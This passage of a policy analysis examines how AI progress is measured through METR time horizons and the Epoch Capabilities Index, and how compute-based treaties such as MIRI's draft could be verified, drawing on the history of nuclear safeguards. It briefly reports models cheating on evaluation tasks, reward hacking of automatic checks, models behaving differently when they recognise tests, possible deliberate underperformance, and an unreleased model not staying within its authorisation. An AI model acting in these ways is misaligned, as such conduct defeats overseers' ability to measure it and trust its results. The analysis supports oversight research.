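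| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which largely determine the upper end of the curve. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other test results from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable judgement about one model, but because it relies partly on the trend, it is little help in determining whether the trend has broken.

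This problem may get worse as developers use more RL, because training that rewards passing an automatic check can also reward finding flaws in the check. More generally, models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a score is an imperfect guide to their behaviour in ordinary use.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

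Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models were the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in measured time horizons as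 models passed through that range may reflect the tasks more than the models.

RL may have temporarily steepened the trend. *METR time horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as RL takes up a sizeable share of compute. This prediction fits Ord's argument that further gains from RL require increasing amounts of compute.

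### Work that a program can mark

Most benchmarks need answers that a program can check, and RL works best on tasks with such answers. Scores could therefore rise quickly while models improve more slowly at work that is harder to grade. A change in training methods would then change what the scores mean, even if the tests stayed the same.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks and others that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

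Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. Naam estimates that models complete real tasks with an 80% success rate when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

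Part of that gap comes from how people measured the time. METR's testers start without any background on a task, whereas a company's own expert might finish it up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of roughly three to four times. Researchers may also give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would make progress look slower. Naam's figures are good evidence that a time horizon should not be read as the length of an ordinary working task, but weaker evidence about how fast capability is growing.

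### What companies hold back

Even an accurate test covers only the models a company makes available. OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations, and the version it released to the public refuses advanced hacking requests. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced at the end of September 2026. That month Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

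Companies can also publish a model's work without releasing the model. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased system (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs that software can check, although OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians can judge such results without access to the system, so the results are unusually good evidence that it can do advanced work. But a collection of successes doesn't show how often the system succeeds unless the company also reports the failures and how much computation it used.

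METR has provided the best public evidence on the gap between released and unreleased models. Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff for 11 weeks. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the data included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. The first had therefore been complete for at least three months when METR published its report on 5 November. At 15 points a year, a three-month delay corresponds to about 4 points on Epoch AI's index.

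Including unreleased models made less difference to the estimated rate of progress. According to the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, the company's models had improved 1.7 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on its own version of the index. METR included unreleased models and estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's estimate is well within that interval.

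The internal data may matter more for deciding what kind of change took place. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have claimed that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then improved at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Outsiders can't fully check this, because most of the supporting evidence remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended this as a way to avoid showing other developers how to go faster.

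Selective reporting affects released models too. Most of Astra's launch scores came from OpenAI, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's rival model, Fable 5, had no published ARC-AGI-3 result to compare. METR doesn't cover every recent model either. In August 2026, its page still listed GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 without a time horizon.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

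An index can keep measuring progress after any single test saturates. Suppose models A and B are scored on an easy test, and models B and C on a harder one. B's two results show how much harder the second test is, so an analyst can compare A with C without a shared test. The ECI applies this idea to many models and tests at once. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and was using 41 by June 2026.

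Epoch AI fits the S-shaped curve to all the scores to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable the model is.

The calculation uses no information about release dates or training compute, so the index won't show a steady relationship with compute merely because someone assumed one. This makes it suitable for recalibrating compute. The index can also reflect a gain from RL or longer reasoning without an analyst having to decide how much the extra computation should count.

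Combining tests reduces some of the problems with individual scores but doesn't remove them. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of companies publishing only their best results, but developers can still tune models to particular benchmarks. Scores also come from different test harnesses, and Ho and colleagues say they still need to be made properly comparable.

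### Stability or continual repair

The index is the strongest evidence that published results are still useful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Over this period, developers moved to reasoning models and used much more RL, and several well-known tests saturated.

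The index's growth is consistent with METR's time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 15 points a year, horizons would double every four months, which is about what METR found. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures could share an error because both rely heavily on tasks that can be scored automatically.

Neither result establishes that capability itself grew steadily. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. For example, the same series of models rises in a straight line when measured in index points, but exponentially when measured by time horizon in hours. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but this depends on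 whether the S-shaped curve correctly describes how scores rise.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking can put people above models on one kind of test and below them on the other, so *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four scales. A model built for one dangerous specialty could likewise have a modest overall score.

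Epoch AI has to keep finding harder tests for the index, because a model that scores above 90% on most of the available ones no longer has the four informative results the index requires. New results can also slightly change earlier index scores. OpenAI's o1, for example, has 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Such small revisions don't matter for following a trend, but they would complicate a law that set a limit at a particular score.

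Adding harder tests doesn't alone explain the index's steady rise. It gives better models room to score higher but doesn't determine how much higher they score, and the calculation doesn't use models' release dates. However, if most of the tests Epoch AI adds resembled the tasks that developers use for RL, the index could continue smoothly while becoming a narrower measure. METR's results on judgement suggest that this is a real possibility. The index is therefore fairly good evidence of public models' relative ability and recent pace of progress on checkable tasks, provided that somebody keeps updating it.

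The public index might still miss an acceleration at one company. Epoch AI's figures show no doubling in the pace of the best public models after October 2025, although Anthropic's rate nearly doubled on its own version of the index. Both findings can be correct. Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with the leaders. The public index also excludes unreleased models. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. Ho and colleagues designed their framework partly to detect rapid accelerations, but it can detect one only after the models that show it are available for testing.

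### Companies that publish and states that may not

A company's published score is roughly a minimum for what it can build, unless leaked test problems or cheating have made the score too high. The company may have a better system in private, and a better harness may get more out of the same model. A regulator with legal powers can ask about both.

A rival state's capability is much harder to infer from published scores. An American company's result shows that current methods can reach a certain level. Combined with estimates of how quickly others catch up, the result suggests when a rival with enough chips could reach the same level. It does not show whether the rival has tried or succeeded, and if the rival publishes no results, that is not evidence that it has made no progress.

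A rival country's published models can make it look more or less advanced than it is. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release the parameters of many models, so anyone can test them without relying on the developer's figures. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, in which case the models are further behind than their scores suggest. A government could also have a secret model that is ahead of everything its country's companies have released.

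Testing by agreement would help only if the state submitted its real model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that a state might submit a weaker one, and suggests secure hardware to confirm that the tested and deployed models are the same. Current chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. The state could also make its real model do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, when testing GPT-5, looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the measured capabilities might be misleading. Both checks required the developer's cooperation, which an analyst studying a secret programme would not have.

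## What changing signals do to verification agreements

States that distrust each other's test results can agree to limit training instead. Proposals for such agreements usually set the limit in FLOP, so a given amount of compute has to correspond to about the same level of capability for as long as the agreement lasts. If reaching that level comes to require less compute, one side could build a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

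*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the US and China would enforce the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government would sign it today, but they explain their numbers in enough detail for others to test them.

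### What MIRI's numbers assume

| Limit in the draft | Assumption behind it | Changes that strain it |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^24 FLOP | Models trained with less are not dangerous | Efficiency gains, distillation, inference scaling |
| No post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Less than this can't make an existing model dangerous | Reinforcement learning |
| Reporting and approval above 10^22 FLOP | Smaller runs are harmless | Efficiency gains, distillation |
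| Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | Smaller clusters can't finish a banned run in a useful time | Distributed training, efficiency gains |

Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold at 10^24 FLOP because they don't expect models trained with less compute to be dangerous with 2025 methods. They also wanted a safety margin, since nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If training methods become only three times more efficient each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit about a year after its release in December 2024.

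*Taking control* (2023) proposed the same limit, a ban above 10^24 FLOP, two years before the draft. At the same threefold rate, a run of that size in late 2025 was equivalent to one of about 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, so the later proposal permits considerably more capable models. Other proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). That range is far wider than a few years of efficiency gains would explain, which suggests disagreement about which models are dangerous.

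The limit on post-training is lower because it has to cover models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could stop people from using those models, so the draft's limit is meant to stop people from greatly improving them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes this limit less effective. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, or roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the limit would have stopped it about a sixth of the way through. But RL produces the largest gains per unit of compute early in the run. On the curve that Ord derived from OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16 points to a mathematics score. If DeepSeek's model followed the same curve, stopping at the limit would have reduced its 61-point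 gain by about 12 points.

The rule on clusters is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s, using an 8-bit number format at 50% utilisation, would reach the reporting threshold in

10^22 ÷ (16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds

or about a week. They would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues call somewhat impractical. By the same arithmetic, they would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks. Someone with two ordinary servers could therefore break that ban without owning enough chips to come under monitoring.

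Distributed training weakens the rule further. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Participants in the Covenant-72B run needed only 0.5 gigabits per second, so a search for fast links would have missed them. Each participant's eight newer chips would still have exceeded the limits on speed and memory, but a developer trying to evade the treaty would choose smaller sites.

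Efficiency gains also shrink the clusters that inspectors need to find. If efficiency triples every year, training that needs 16 H100s today would need only one H100 after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and those of 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

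The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which appears to leave out the computation an older model uses to write training data. A developer using distillation could therefore choose a large model that predates the treaty as the teacher and count only the student's training. Inspectors could object if the student's run exceeded 10^22 FLOP, because the draft's rules on training methods also cover data generation, but nobody would check smaller runs.

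The draft at least lets the head of the coalition's technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the US and China would both have to agree to keep the change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests running a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. MIRI's monitored runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, could supply that evidence. But they would only show what compliant developers can do with approved methods, and a secret programme might have better methods.

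### Missed violations and false alarms

Inspectors can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about permitted work. The threshold can also be wrong, by permitting a dangerous model or banning a harmless one. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous models through but makes the other three errors more common.

If the coalition lowered the reporting threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, 16 H100s would reach it in about 17 hours instead of a week. Many small, harmless academic experiments would then need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

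A lower threshold also requires more precise measurement. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors check the record, partly by re-running some of the work on machines that both sides trust. The operator has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned run. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's data, could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors could explain 99% of that, the remaining 1% would be enough for about 46 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

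Inspectors would have to account for all but about 2% of that site's capacity to rule out a single run of 10^26 FLOP there, and all but 0.02% to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP. Ordinary breakdowns and idle time could easily exceed the smaller margin, so inspectors would have to choose between accepting unexplained gaps and accusing honest operators.

Hidden sites create a similar problem. Suppose that one building contains an undeclared cluster and an intelligence service is screening buildings to find it. The service recognises a real cluster 90% of the time and wrongly flags 3% of other buildings. If the threshold is high, perhaps only 200 buildings have enough power to qualify, and about six are false alarms. If it is low, 20,000 might qualify, with about 600 false alarms. These figures are invented, but MIRI's draft does limit challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites,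 to 20 a year in each country. With the high threshold, inspectors could visit every flagged building and would have a 90% chance of finding the violation. With the low threshold, that chance would fall to about 3% if they had no other way to rank the alarms.

The countries could agree to more inspections, but the draft requires the coalition's Executive Council to approve each one by consensus. Since the US and China would be its first members, either could block an inspection on its own territory, which would look suspicious but wouldn't prove anything.

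False alarms would also be dangerous under this treaty. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and allows other states to act pre-emptively in self-defence. A suspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose that short deadline hoping that states would wait for a ruling before acting. More alarms would make it harder to rule on each in time.

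### How four studies would check compliance

Some of this difficulty comes from using training compute as the limit. The main studies of verification differ in how much they rely on it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, describes ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, grouped by the access they need. Some, such as satellite imaging, work without the suspected state's cooperation, while others need on-site inspectors or special rules for hardware. Methods for finding training runs above a given size are more vulnerable to changes in training than methods for finding data centres, which remain useful whatever the owner does there.

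Scher and Thiergart cover three tasks: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not performing a large training run, and confirming that a state has submitted the right model for testing. Only the second depends heavily on training compute. They chose that task partly because a compute limit divides the problem into clear steps, and they warn that later agreements may need to focus on post-training or inference. They point out that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

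In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assumed that developers could train across many sites with little loss and that efficiency might improve quickly. They therefore looked for a way to check any rule about what computers in a data centre do. Equipment in the data centre would produce a short code for each piece of data, including programs and models. The code would reveal nothing about the data but would change if the data changed. Later, the operator would submit the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured. If the data still matched its code, inspectors could run tests on it there without either side seeing the other's secrets.

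Such a system could verify a limit on FLOP, a ban on a training method or a requirement to test for weapons knowledge. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify such rules in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices attached to the network might take only months of focused work to design and install, but new features inside AI chips would take years to spread. Rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify because few armed forces would allow the necessary access.

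Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also aim to check models, data and code. They propose six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

If one of these failed, another might still reveal a violation. The last three need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

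| Study | What inspectors would check | Reliance on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Unauthorised training runs and data centres | High for training runs, low for data centres |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip locations, size of training runs, identity of tested models | High for the second task only |
| Harack and colleagues | Programs, data and models used in data centres | Low |
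| Baker and colleagues | Whether declarations account for all large-scale chip use | Low for the rules, but covers only large-scale use |

Baker and colleagues study only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 H100s for 90 days, so MIRI's ban applies to runs well below that scale. Baker and colleagues also let their definition of "large-scale" rise with the frontier, so their methods suit a relative threshold better than an absolute one. They acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when someone runs it on a small scale.

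All four studies still depend on knowing where the chips are, and the UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025) also presents computing hardware as a good point for verification. Inspectors who can read the code and data no longer need to infer what kind of model was trained from the size of its training run, but they still need to know they have seen all the computers.

### Checks that survive a change of method

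A chip inventory stays valid whether developers use the chips for pre-training, RL or answering customers. MIRI's draft treaty would give each state 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. Each state would then update its register every 90 days. The coalition would approve each transfer in advance. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction. Participating states would reveal the size and location of their computing capacity, possibly including military sites. The inventory would miss chips smuggled before the treaty began, since these may have left no useful records.

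With a list of approved methods, new techniques would lead to false alarms instead of missed violations, provided that inspectors saw the real code. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on the coalition's list, so inspectors would stop a run that used a new technique whether or not it was dangerous.

That protection would require developers to disclose all their training code and data before starting a run, and inspectors from both the US and China to approve the run in writing. Companies would in effect be showing their trade secrets to their main foreign rivals. Re-running work in a neutral data centre might reduce the exposure, but nobody has built one yet.

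States could apply the same idea to inference by letting chips run only approved models. Checking this would be easier than checking every possible use of a model, but customers would have to wait for approval of each new version.

Switching chips off is the check that depends least on AI methods. Inspectors need only confirm that the hardware has no power, without looking at any code or data. The draft requires a shutdown wherever monitoring can't show that chips are complying. The owner discloses little but loses everything the chips could have earned, and the public loses the services they provided. Barnett treats shutdown as a last resort because of these losses.

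Whistleblowers and staff interviews can also reveal many kinds of violation. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to people who report violations and to their families. But a state can staff a secret project with its most loyal people, and smaller training runs need fewer people. Efficiency gains therefore weaken this check too, though less directly than they weaken a compute threshold.

The draft also suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips, but these limits are more likely to stop working as training methods change. According to the draft's commentary, they rely on the algorithms of 2025, and training methods such as DiLoCo already work over slow connections.

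### Barnett's closing window

Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. He considers a regime based on MIRI's draft and argues that its compute threshold works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training threatens the first condition, while better algorithms threaten both.

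Barnett describes 15 developments that could make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. Governments could repair faulty monitoring equipment, and a government that refuses inspections could later allow them. Recovering chips from thousands of small owners would be difficult. He rates progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method once others have learned it.

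These losses can also reinforce one another. Cheaper training could lead someone to build a catastrophically dangerous model, which for Barnett includes any model that could substantially speed up the development of other dangerous ones. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. The parameters of the leading open models fit in about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Developers also save many copies during training, so even an honest government might not be able to prove that it had deleted them all. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference on small clusters as well as training on large ones.

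Barnett suggests that if dangerous results need a lot of inference compute, only large, monitored sites might be able to produce them. But in the earlier example of heavy inference, a model right at MIRI's limit took about two hours per answer on a single H100, so an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could produce around 200 answers a day.

The permission to keep using existing models also depends on when the treaty begins. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, just running AI systems didn't obviously seem to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. The best score by a public model on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 17 points since then, so anyone negotiating a treaty now would have to make that judgement again.

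Nobody knows where the point of no return is for any of these developments, so Barnett recommends acting early. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring technology and require companies to report what their models can do, but he does not propose a halt. The uncertainty supports these measures better than an immediate ban, because they would sacrifice much less if the danger turned out to be small.

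### Restricting research

Barnett thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as training. MIRI's draft restricts both, and its research restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, distributed training that could evade monitoring, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. States could not fund, host, teach or publish research the coalition had prohibited.

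The restrictions are meant to keep the thresholds meaningful. If they slowed the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, it would take more than ten years, instead of two and a half, before one H100 could do the work of 16. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress, and a similar breakthrough could arrive without warning.

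Restricting research on training methods would seriously harm legitimate work. More efficient training saves electricity and helps universities that can't afford large clusters. MIRI's draft exempts specific applications such as medical diagnosis, but the same improvement can often help both a medical model and a general one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it because they believe the alternative carries a substantial risk of human extinction, so readers who think that risk is much lower have little reason to accept the restrictions.

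Limits on AI research would be harder to verify than limits on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could plausibly interview a group of that size and notice if its members disappeared into a secret programme. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic training in the field. Scher and colleagues concede that a small project might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Interviews would also be much less useful if AI systems were doing the research.

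Better training data may account for much of the recent gain in efficiency, and the draft's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data. But a team filtering text for a permitted model does much the same work as a team looking for a way to train a prohibited model with less compute, so an inspector would have to judge the purpose of the work.

The historical precedents are mixed. US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, and in 1975 biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The US used arms-export rules to limit the spread of cryptography until 1996, but strong encryption software still spread worldwide during the 1990s. This suggests that controls on software and published ideas are much harder to maintain than controls on materials.

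A more basic objection is that the thresholds may not match how dangerous a model is. Baker and colleagues caution that states could verify perfectly that a model used fewer than a given number of operations and still not know whether the rule addressed the risk. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they use compute, which can be known in advance.

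That is a reasonable defence of a conservative limit, but it doesn't show that 10^24 FLOP separates safe models from dangerous ones. Dozens of models above the limit were in ordinary use when MIRI published its draft, so the ban would cover many that had not caused a catastrophe. If research continued in secret, a model below the limit could eventually be more dangerous than any of them.

### The move to centrifuges

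Nuclear inspectors have faced a change of method before. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same equipment can enrich uranium to the 3–5% typically used in power stations or to the roughly 90% usually needed for weapons.

In the first decades of the nuclear age, the main method of enriching uranium was gaseous diffusion. Operators turned uranium into a gas and pumped it through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they passed through a little more often. Each barrier made so little difference that a plant needed thousands of stages, each with its own pumps and cooling. The main building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about half a mile long. In the 1950s, the three American diffusion plants used several per cent of the country's electricity.

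A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a tall, narrow cylinder, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. One machine separates the isotopes much more effectively than one diffusion stage, and operators link many machines in a cascade. Centrifuges need around 50 kilowatt-hours for each unit of enrichment work, compared with about 2,400 for diffusion. Producing enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units. Spread over a year, that is an average of about 30 kilowatts:

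5,000 × 50 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 29 kilowatts

Older centrifuges need several times more, but even they can run in a building that looks like an ordinary workshop.

Intelligence services could therefore no longer rely on the huge buildings, power lines and waste heat that had made enrichment conspicuous. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the Natanz enrichment site in 2002, and Western leaders revealed another, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. Inspectors also had less time, because a state with a declared plant for reactor fuel could switch to weapons material much faster. A diffusion plant could take months to begin producing highly enriched uranium, while a centrifuge cascade reaches steady operation within hours or days.

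Safeguards, the system of inspections and accounting run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), changed in stages. In 1983, the agency and several countries with centrifuges agreed on short-notice visits to the halls where the machines ran. Inspectors could look for signs of highly enriched uranium, but the agreement limited their visits to protect the centrifuge designs. Harack and colleagues describe the same trade-off for AI, where the openness needed to prove compliance can expose secrets.

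The larger change followed the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme while allowing visits to its declared sites. The discovery showed that inspectors could count material at declared sites and still miss an entire undeclared programme. Iraq had relied mainly on an enrichment method that used a lot of electricity and did not involve centrifuges, so centrifuges were not the only reason for reform.

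The IAEA's Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, requires states to declare much more information, including their uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. Scher and colleagues report that 144 states accepted such inspections by June 2025. The agency also uses intelligence from member states and operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

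Even physical traces can cause false alarms. In 2003, inspectors in Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium, a possible sign of secret production. The IAEA later concluded that most of the contamination had probably arrived on imported second-hand equipment. Resolving the question took about two years, whereas MIRI's draft allows five days for an explanation.

As large plants became a less reliable signal, the IAEA paid more attention to parts, suppliers, research and people. Proposals to track AI chips and interview researchers take a similar approach. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the first few treaties between the US and the Soviet Union relied entirely on remote monitoring. States later accepted closer inspection, which gives some hope that verification can become more intrusive when remote signals are no longer enough.

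The comparison has limits, some of which make AI easier to verify. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a state can't easily make its own in a workshop. Centrifuges are also difficult to make, but several countries have built them with imported components.

Other differences make AI harder to control. The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb didn't shrink as centrifuges improved, so the IAEA could rely on a fairly stable standard. Inspectors can also weigh and track uranium, and handling it leaves particles behind, while a trained model can be copied in minutes without leaving any comparable trace.

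The two regimes also must meet different standards. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The treaty survived and probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that prevents even one state or company from succeeding.

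## Signals proposed as supplements or replacements

Researchers and governments have proposed several other signals to supplement or replace training compute. Published test scores saturate and leave out unreleased models, while chip inventories show how much computing a country has but not how it is used. Newer proposals would monitor an AI company as a whole, how it runs its models, how much of its research AI does, or what its models can do when outsiders test them from inside the company. The four tests applied to compute also apply to these signals.

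### Rules that apply to companies

When a threshold applies to individual models, a regulator must decide which operations belong to which model. A company-level trigger avoids that question because it is based on how much a company earns, how much it spends on AI research, or how much computation it uses in total. Once the company passes the limit, duties apply to everything it develops.

The hypothetical model from the discussion of legal counts illustrates the advantage of counting a company's total compute. That model fell just under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP because the rules excluded the compute used for its teacher and its synthetic data. If one company did all the work, its total was about four times the threshold. Publishing the synthetic data or starting a new pre-training run would not lower that total.

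Company-level duties can also apply before there is a product, which is part of Ord's case for them.

American states have begun to put such triggers into law. Illinois enacted one in SB 315. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. The revenue test applies only to developers that also meet the compute test, so a company that earns billions but trains no model above 10^26 FLOP is still outside the law.

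Revenue is the easiest of the three measures to check, because auditors already examine it. But a laboratory funded by investors could build a frontier model before it earns much revenue. Research spending shows up sooner, but companies have some freedom in what they label as AI research. A rule based on chip purchases would miss a developer such as OpenAI, which has rented most of its computing capacity.

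Total compute is closer to capability, but a limit on it is awkward to set. A company that ran 8,000 H100s all year at 40% utilisation would perform

8,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

A yearly limit of 10^26 would therefore cover many businesses that only run other people's models. Counting only research and training would exclude them, but the regulator would again have to separate training from inference, which the company total was meant to avoid. A higher limit works better, but it would cover only the largest companies.

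Company-level triggers can miss small firms that use efficient methods. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, so such a firm could stay far below any of these triggers. This gap matters most for dangers that don't depend on who is ahead, and in this respect the triggers behave like relative thresholds. They are also of little use between states, because a secret government programme has no revenue or published accounts.

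### Declared inference budgets and logs

Other proposals deal with computation spent when a model is used. Caparelli Piochi designed three as technical additions to the EU's code of practice and presented them at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

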